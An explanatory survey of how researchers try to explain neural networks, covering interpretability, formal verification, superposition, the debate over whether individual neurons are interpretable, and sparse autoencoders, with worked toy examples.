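# Interpretability, formal verification and the theory of learned representations as ways of explaining large neural networks

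## What it means to explain a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic units. Its settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's design. Today's chatbots, image classifiers and translation systems use such networks. Their builders can train them and measure what they do, but usually cannot explain how a trained network arrives at a particular answer. Three research fields work on this problem. Interpretability researchers try to find out what computation a trained network performs. Formal verification researchers try to prove statements about a network's behaviour on every input in some range. Researchers who study the theory of learned representations try to explain why training produces the internal structure it does.

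### Layers, weights and activations

A neural network is built from layers, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) write this as f(Ax + b), where x is the input list, A is a table of weights, b is the list of constants and f is the nonlinear function. A common choice for f is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without the nonlinear function, a single layer could replace any stack of layers, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

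The numbers in A and b are the network's weights, or parameters, which stay fixed while the network runs. The numbers the network computes internally for a given input are its activations. A neuron is a unit in a hidden layer (one between input and output), and its activation is a single number. Training usually starts from random weights. In a procedure called gradient descent, a program measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats these steps many times.

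### Transformers

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers. That list is the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the update that a layer makes to the stream h in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

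h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since every update is an addition, the final vector equals the original token vector plus all the layers' updates. The model then converts the vector at the last position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and those scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention moves information between positions in a text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", a word near the start, so the model has to carry information from there to the end. Attention heads do this kind of work, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current position and another list, called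 a key, from each position it can look back to. It scores how well each key matches the query, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the current position.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It is a small, ordinary neural network that computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function, then computes weighted sums again. Its middle step is typically much wider than the residual stream, and the units in that step are the neurons of a language model. Some recent models split up the MLP. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes MLP layers divided into "experts", with a routing rule that sends each token to only some of them.

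### Full access without understanding

Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the French company Mistral had put the weights of a new model online (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, record any activation, change any weight and run the same input again. Neuroscientists have never had this kind of access to a brain. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call the central challenge "complexity", not "opacity".

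Even thirteen parameters can be enough to cause trouble. Bollig sets two networks side by side, both with two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output. In one of them every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and the whole network comes to

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms add up to x₂, so the output is x₂ plus any amount by which x₁ exceeds it, which is the larger of the two inputs. A patient reader can work this out from the weights alone. The other network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and Bollig remarks that it is less clear what it computes. Its output is close to the maximum for some inputs: it returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. For −3 and −2, however, all three hidden neurons are at zero, so it returns only the final constant, 0.07, although the maximum is −2.

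Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we lack a compact explanation of how trained networks work. A researcher can define an image-recognition network in under 100 lines of code and understand every line. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can turn them into an account of how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short one leaves out a great deal that matters. They suspect that broadly capable networks are like Go, because much of what the weights hold is particular facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and clowns hold them) that no rule can compress. They recommend studying how networks learn, because the learning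 rules, at least, are short.

By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture that wherever a network has learned to handle unseen data, humans can understand the algorithm it uses. They concede that without this assumption, reverse-engineering networks is hopeless. Nobody has proved either view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know a network's implementation completely but mostly don't know its goal or algorithm. The algorithm may also be hard to find by studying neurons one at a time, since a network may store more properties of its input than it has neurons by overlapping them (superposition).

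### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to explain completely helps to separate the kinds of explanation. Take

r(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

The network is a small MLP with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It returns zero for negative inputs, the input itself for inputs between 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 for anything larger. An input of 0.3 gives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and an input of 0.8 gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

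*How does it compute this?* Below zero, both neurons are off. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first neuron, ReLU(x), is on, and the output equals the input. Above 0.5, the second neuron also turns on and cancels any further increase from the first, so the output stays at 0.5. Interpretability researchers look for this kind of answer because it identifies the parts and what each contributes. The answer can also be tested. If the second neuron caps the output, deleting it should raise the output for an input of 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, and it does.

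Verification researchers begin with a specification, a precise mathematical statement of the property to be proved. Here, it is that r(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x between −1 and 1. This needs a proof because there are infinitely many inputs to test. The three cases above prove it for two neurons. For larger networks, researchers compute bounds on the output, which can be looser than the true limits. Writing the specification can be harder than proving it. As Bollig points out, nobody can state in mathematics when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore specify narrower properties such as robustness, which means that no input change below a stated size alters the answer.

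*Why would training find these two neurons?* A person chose the weights of r by hand. Suppose that someone instead trains a two-neuron network on examples of the capped function. If all the examples lie below 0.5, the first neuron fits them perfectly by itself and nothing in the data calls for a second. Examples from the whole range do not single out r either, because of networks like this one:

s(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(−x)

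It too has two hidden neurons, and it agrees with r at every input.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | r(x) | ReLU(0.5 − x) | ReLU(−x) | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The starting weights and the rule for updating them must therefore determine which pair of neurons training settles on. Such questions belong to the theory of learned representations. Simon and colleagues, who work on this theory, hope that their field will become the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology.

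### What to ask of an explanation

Suppose someone explains r by writing down the formula for s. The formula gives the right output for every input but misdescribes how r computes it. In s, neither hidden neuron matters once the input passes 0.5, whereas in r both are on and deleting either one changes the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. From here on, "faithfulness" alone means explanatory faithfulness.

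Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but false, the judge may be worse off than with any other kind. Anybody can check by hand whether an explanation of r is faithful. An explanation of a language model may be an English sentence about billions of multiplications, so researchers rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

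Completeness is separate from faithfulness. Wang and colleagues call an account of a task complete if it includes all the components that the model uses for that task. "The first neuron passes positive inputs through" is a faithful but incomplete account of r, because it omits the cap. If the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, this account gives the right output for three quarters of them and its average error is only 0.0625, but at x = 1 it is off by 0.5. A researcher who tested only inputs below 0.5 would not notice the error.

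A full list of the weights is as faithful and complete as an explanation can be. That list has seven numbers for r, but for a model with a trillion weights it would take almost 32,000 years to read at one number per second, so brevity has to count too. However, a brief explanation can leave out the mechanism. "It clips the input to between 0 and 0.5" is shorter than any account of the neurons and exactly right at every input, but it doesn't describe the neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion to their first paper, list three possible measures of brevity: the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. They warn that different measures can rank the same explanations differently.

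The remaining criterion is whether an explanation predicts unseen cases. *Evaluating Explanations* separates how well an explanation fits the data its author already had from how well it predicts later data. The guess that Bollig's second network computes a maximum was within about 0.2 on all three known cases but failed on the fourth. Barez and colleagues propose a direct test in which people predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs with and without the explanation, and only the improvement counts. An explanation can predict well without being faithful, though, as s shows. Similarly, Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), observes that a scaling law, a formula relating a model's performance to its size and training data, may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

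*Evaluating Explanations* describes two teams that studied what appeared to be the same model on the same algorithmic task. Each team produced an explanation that looked valid, but the mechanisms they proposed contradict each other. Without agreed criteria, readers had no principled way to choose between them.

### When a method counts as mature

Call a method mature if it predicts behaviour on new cases, with a stated error, at the size of the models in use.

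Requiring an explanation to predict new cases rules out accounts that fit only hand-picked examples. Barez and colleagues count this selective use of examples among the main weaknesses of current interpretability work. The stated error is measured differently in each field. An interpretability researcher who claims to know what a component does can predict the effect of deleting it and report how far the measured effect differs from the prediction. In formal verification, a proved bound holds for every input in its stated set, so the error is the distance between the bound and the true maximum or minimum. A theorist can predict the result of a training run before it happens and then compare the prediction with the result.

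Size is the hardest requirement to meet. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). A technique that works on r or GPT-2 small may well carry over to models of that size, but by this definition it is not mature until someone has shown that it does.

A method can be useful long before it meets this strict definition of maturity. For example, a tool that finds some of a model's faults is useful even if nobody knows what share it misses. The definition also favours prediction over the other criteria, so a scaling law could meet it while explaining very little. Whether a mature method also gives a faithful explanation has to be judged separately.

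## Neurons, features and superposition

An explanation of a network has to describe some of its parts. In the network r, those parts were two hidden neurons, each with one role. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and researchers disagree about whether to describe them one at a time or look for patterns across many of them. Barez and colleagues recount that Hinton and others were already discussing in 1986 how a network might represent one concept across several units. By 2016, other researchers had found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

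### Neurons and directions

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher can't tell from a high activation in that neuron alone which of the two is in the picture, but might be able to by also looking at the activations of other neurons.

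Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents each meaningful concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and represents two features: "this text is French" and "this text is about cooking". French text adds 0.6 to the first neuron's activation and 0.8 to the second's, so the direction for French is (0.6, 0.8). The direction for cooking is (0.8, −0.6). A French recipe therefore gives activations of 1.4 and 0.2.

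A feature's readout is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the feature's direction. For the French recipe, the French readout is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, and the cooking readout is 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1. An English recipe gives activations of 0.8 and −0.6, so its French readout is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Each neuron responds to both features, but both can still be read exactly because their directions are at right angles.

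A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions that are not all at right angles.

People often confuse these three ideas. Polysemanticity is an observed property of a neuron. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how a network represents a feature, and superposition concerns how many features share one space. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, on how polysemanticity and superposition are related. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. In the French recipe example, two features in two neurons were enough to make both neurons polysemantic.

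### Three features in two dimensions

If a network represents three features, a, b and c, in two dimensions, the best it can do is space their directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, for instance at (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87). Each feature's readout then also includes −½ times each of the other two features, because the dot product of two unit vectors 120 degrees apart is −½.

| Features on | Stored activations | Readouts of a, b, c | After ReLU | Right answer |
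|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| a and b | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

With one feature on, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two on, both are read out at half strength. Doubling every readout would correct this, but would make the readout too large when only one feature is on. With all three on, the directions cancel, and the activations are the same as when no feature is on. A weak feature can also be read as zero when a strong one is on. For example, if a is on at 1 and b at 0.4, the readout of b is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero.

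Whether superposition is useful depends on sparsity, meaning how rarely features are on. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, and each feature is on independently and equally often. With superposition, the network gets an input wrong whenever two or more features are on. Without it, the network can store two features at right angles and ignore the third, but then it gets an input wrong whenever the third is on. If each feature is on half the time, both methods fail on 50% of inputs. If each is on 10% of the time, superposition fails on 2.8% and the alternative on 10%. At 1%, the figures are 0.03% and 1%. Most properties of text are rare in this way, since few sentences are about any particular city, chemical or film.

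Superposition works better in higher dimensions because features interfere less with each other. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles, and projecting a unit vector along one onto the other typically gives a value of about 0.016 in size. If a hundred other features are active at once, their combined interference is around 0.16, which a network can tolerate when the signal is 1, but if 4,000 are active, the interference is about as large as the signal.

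Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, and they varied how often the features were on. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were always on represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was on only a tenth of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. These experiments showed that gradient descent can find superposition when it lowers the loss, but large networks might still behave differently. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Elhage and colleagues said their best check was whether the toy models' predictions matched what researchers had observed about polysemantic neurons. The case for superposition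 in real networks therefore relied on examples like the cat-and-car neuron.

Superposition may also be more likely in some parts of a network than in others. Linsefors (2026, *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a transformer near its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. In GPT-2 small, for example, 36,864 MLP neurons all add to a residual stream with 768 dimensions. If a tenth of those neurons each contribute a distinct feature, the stream has to hold more features than it has dimensions.

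### The classic cases, reread

By 2023, neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis. Researchers at Anthropic had rated the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. Researchers at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most lenient measure. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

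In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and contributed to much of the work he now criticises, including the OpenAI project. He says researchers misread the classic evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. When several things do share a neuron, in his view, they are usually related, and the history of training shows how. He also argues that most neurons in current language models have one main job, so researchers can study a network's own neurons and connections without first training another network to untangle them.

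In Cammarata's new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The older reading is that the neuron responds to both cats and cars. Both readings fit the pictures that made the neuron famous, but only the new one predicts a response to V shapes in pictures with neither a cat nor a car.

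In *Zoom In* (2020), Cammarata, Chris Olah and others showed a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to read out. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a serious objection, because storing a feature in superposition is only useful if something later reads it out, as in the example of the three features. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published one.

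Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the researchers who first studied them. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which made the late layers overflow, and weak tools, which made them look worse. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that other researchers had since invented to help deep layers learn. He finds 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars of all kinds, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. This is evidence against the idea that lack of room causes arbitrary packing, because the small versions should then have been the most tangled.

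The retrained network is the strongest evidence of the three cases because retraining changed a suspected cause and produced a different result. It shows that a shortage of neurons was not enough to make them hard to interpret. But the network is an image classifier, and "easy to interpret" is a judgement about labels. The result also leaves open whether a language model's features, which are far more numerous, fit as easily into its neurons.

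### Recursive generalization and the 90% estimate

Some neurons still respond to seemingly unrelated things, and Cammarata thinks most of them result from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to cases similar to those it already detects, then to cases similar to the new ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it polysemantic. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, they too were extending to similar cases.

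If he is right about recursive generalization, a researcher can use the training history to find out why particular things share a neuron. Under superposition, the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of the things that share a neuron would reveal little about the others.

Cammarata's figures for language models are for neuron poles. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, a gate and a second value, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, a gate input of 3 gives a gate value of about 2.86, so a second value of 2 gives an activation of 5.7 and a second value of −2 gives −5.7. Each sign is a pole and may have its own meaning. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots,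 and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The percentage depends on what counts as one thing. One neuron in the audits responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and further technology of the period. That might count as one thing with offshoots or as three things, and a stricter auditor would report a lower percentage. The percentage also depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers, since weaker activations bring in more loosely related material. Cammarata makes these points himself and warns readers not to rely too heavily on any single score. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. The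 older 1.7% came from different models, tools and thresholds, so the gap between it and 90% is weak evidence of how much the networks themselves have changed.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* paraphrases Chris Potts of Stanford University as calling the essay little more than a hunch. Potts also said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, because a person who can choose how broad a label is can find a common thread in almost anything. A count of successful labels is therefore weak evidence unless the labels also predict something.

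### Descriptions that predict

Three weeks later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion containing predictions, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with a router and experts like those of DeepSeek-V4. Cammarata co-wrote the paper.

They began by deleting weak activations. In every layer and for every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right next token, by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, such a rise would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%. That change is small, but an average can hide larger damage on a few difficult tokens.

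Next, Tigges and colleagues asked how many different functions a neuron's strong activations serve. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the results into modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

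Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each, which the researchers tested in three ways.

- *Detection.* A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- *Simulation.* A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token, and the researchers put those predictions in place of the deleted neuron. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
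- *Input writing.* A model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Detection is the easiest of these. Random text seldom mentions anything near Colorado, so even a vague description would do well, whereas passages about Utah would make the test harder. Input writing shows that a description names something that activates the neuron, though other things may activate it too. Simulation comes closest to the standard for a mature method, because it yields a prediction with a stated error. Suppose that deleting a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that a perfect simulation under the same conditions would recover 0.008 of that. A simulation that scores 73% then recovers 0.0058. But the score covers only strong activations in one model, and a model with every neuron simulated at once could behave quite differently,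 since small errors can cancel or accumulate.

These results had precedents. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that models need about as few MLP neurons as sparse-autoencoder features to perform a task, and that around 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) lists individual neurons found in earlier work, including some that detect particular word sequences, some that regulate how confident a prediction is, and some that check whether a number in a sum falls within a certain range.

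### What a neuron adds to the output

A description of when a neuron fires leaves out how the neuron affects the network's output. In r, one neuron fires for positive inputs and the other for inputs above 0.5, and the network subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. Both descriptions would still be true if the network added the outputs, but an input of 0.8 would then give 1.1 instead of 0.5.

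In a transformer, each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied these vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, using the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates internal vectors into words. One neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for text about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron, but it makes the token "John" more likely for both kinds of text. An automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention John.

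Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested two other objections to explaining models by their neurons, that each layer might use its own code and that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were spread out, since it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

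This supports Cammarata's case in a way that his own labels cannot, because the output vector is the same on every occasion apart from its sign and size, which leaves less room to choose favourable examples. What counts as "unrelated" is still a matter of choice. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap use neurons for safety tasks. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

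### More neurons in larger models

The deletion figures of Tigges and colleagues come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rises.

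| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the rise may come from the test, because larger models start from a lower loss and 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute allowance. But this alone is unlikely to explain a 20-fold rise. At one second per neuron, reading a list of the neurons that mattered for a single token would take about four hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than three days for the largest.

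The study measures how many neurons matter, whatever they mean, so it doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron is legible. So far, inneratom-ai has not published a planned test of the 90% estimate. But the study undermines the inference that a model is legible because its neurons are. A hundred neurons may control subject-verb agreement, but preserving nearly all of the largest Gemma 3 model's predictions takes almost three thousand times as many per token.

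Two further findings bear on the figure of 92.2%. First, Tigges and colleagues left intact the shared expert, a part of the MLP that is on for every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, their model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. Second, a router can make neurons look selective whatever they compute, for example by sending their expert only numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. This may be different in the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

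### What descriptions of every neuron would leave out

An accurate description of what activates every neuron in a model, and what each adds to the residual stream, would still miss whatever the model represents only in combinations of neurons. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a loop and the years of history along a curve. If a loop were laid out over two neurons, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day a seventh of a turn further on, the first neuron's activation would be 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday. The two days would differ only in the second neuron's activation, which would be 0.78 on Tuesday and −0.78 on Sunday, so neither neuron alone would represent a day. No single direction would capture the loop either, which is also a problem for the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis. *Goodfire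 researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Cammarata regards the importance of such combinations as an open question.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than principal components did. Principal components are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and each is a combination of neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet, like the original InceptionV1, predates the improvements that made neurons cleaner. If that explains the result, clean neurons are a product of particular designs rather than a general feature of neural networks.

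Descriptions also depend on which texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a friendly reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet. If the corpus had contained no text about storms, the description of the Colorado neuron would have been tidy but would have left out tornadoes. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

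MLP neurons are only one part of a transformer. In the sentence about Mary and John, attention heads carry the name "Mary" to the end, and a complete catalogue of GPT-2 small's neurons would not explain how the heads select it. According to the same second-hand report as Potts's verdict, Nanda considers the work in the October essay interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Even Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he calls MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already but predicts that the residual stream and attention will each need a different tool.

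## Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network used to find what a model represents in combinations of neurons. It has a dictionary of directions in the model's activation space and rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes reverse engineering as splitting a network into parts, describing the parts and checking the descriptions. SAEs are used for the first step, and most of the dispute about them is over whether they split the network into the right parts.

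### Encoder, code and decoder

Let h be the list of activations at one token position, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream. In its standard form, which Barez and colleagues set out, an SAE has three formulas:

Encoder: z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

Decoder: ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Loss: L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

W₁ is a table of weights with one row for each of the m dictionary items, and b₁ is a list of constants. The encoder's output, z, is the sparse code, which has one number per item, most of them zero. Each column of W₂ is an item's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its item's number in the code, then adds the results and the constants b₂ to get the reconstruction ĥ. In the loss, ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared reconstruction error and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using items. Researchers fix every direction's length at 1, because otherwise training could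 reduce the penalty by making the code smaller and the directions longer.

Suppose the dictionary is the superposition example's three directions, 120 degrees apart, and h is (1, 0), which is feature a alone. If the code is the three readouts after ReLU, 1, 0 and 0, the reconstruction is exact, and with λ = 0.2 the loss is 0.2. Lowering the 1 to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.19, with 0.01 from the reconstruction error and 0.18 from the penalty. The penalty therefore makes SAEs underestimate how strongly items are on. Several variants avoid this. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in the code, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each item and leaves values above it unchanged.

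In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder of typical size for GPT-2, with 16,384 items, of which 64 are active at each token. Researchers usually call these items "features", but whether they match the features that the network itself uses is disputed.

Two relatives of the SAE change what the code reconstructs. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output, so its items describe what the MLP does rather than what is present at one point in the network. In the cross-layer version, each item can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs, and researchers use these items to draw attribution graphs of a model's computation. A crosscoder uses a single code to reconstruct several layers, or the same layer in two models so that researchers can compare them.

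### Labels and what they predict

Labelling 16,384 directions by hand is impractical, so researchers use language models to do it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) collected up to 15 passages that most strongly activated a direction and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a short description, such as "math expressions". They then ran the same kind of detection test that Tigges and colleagues used for neurons, with another GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Half of the 100 test passages activated the direction, so guessing scores 0.5. In a finer test, called fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with individual tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

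An average of such scores can mislead. In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine an SAE that would have an excellent average score because nearly every item detects one particular pair of words, even though a few uninterpretable items do all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each item's score by how often the item is on.

As with neurons, such scores concern only what activates an item. To find out what the item does, researchers use steering: they change its number in the code, decode, and put the result back into the model. The May instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two cross-layer transcoder items that both looked like "green", judging by the passages that activated them and the words they promoted. Both were active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Turning down the first changed the answer to "Red", but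 turning down the second had no effect. The second item was connected to later items about hexadecimal colour codes, and turning it down changed the model's answer about the hex value of green from 00FF00 to 0000FF.

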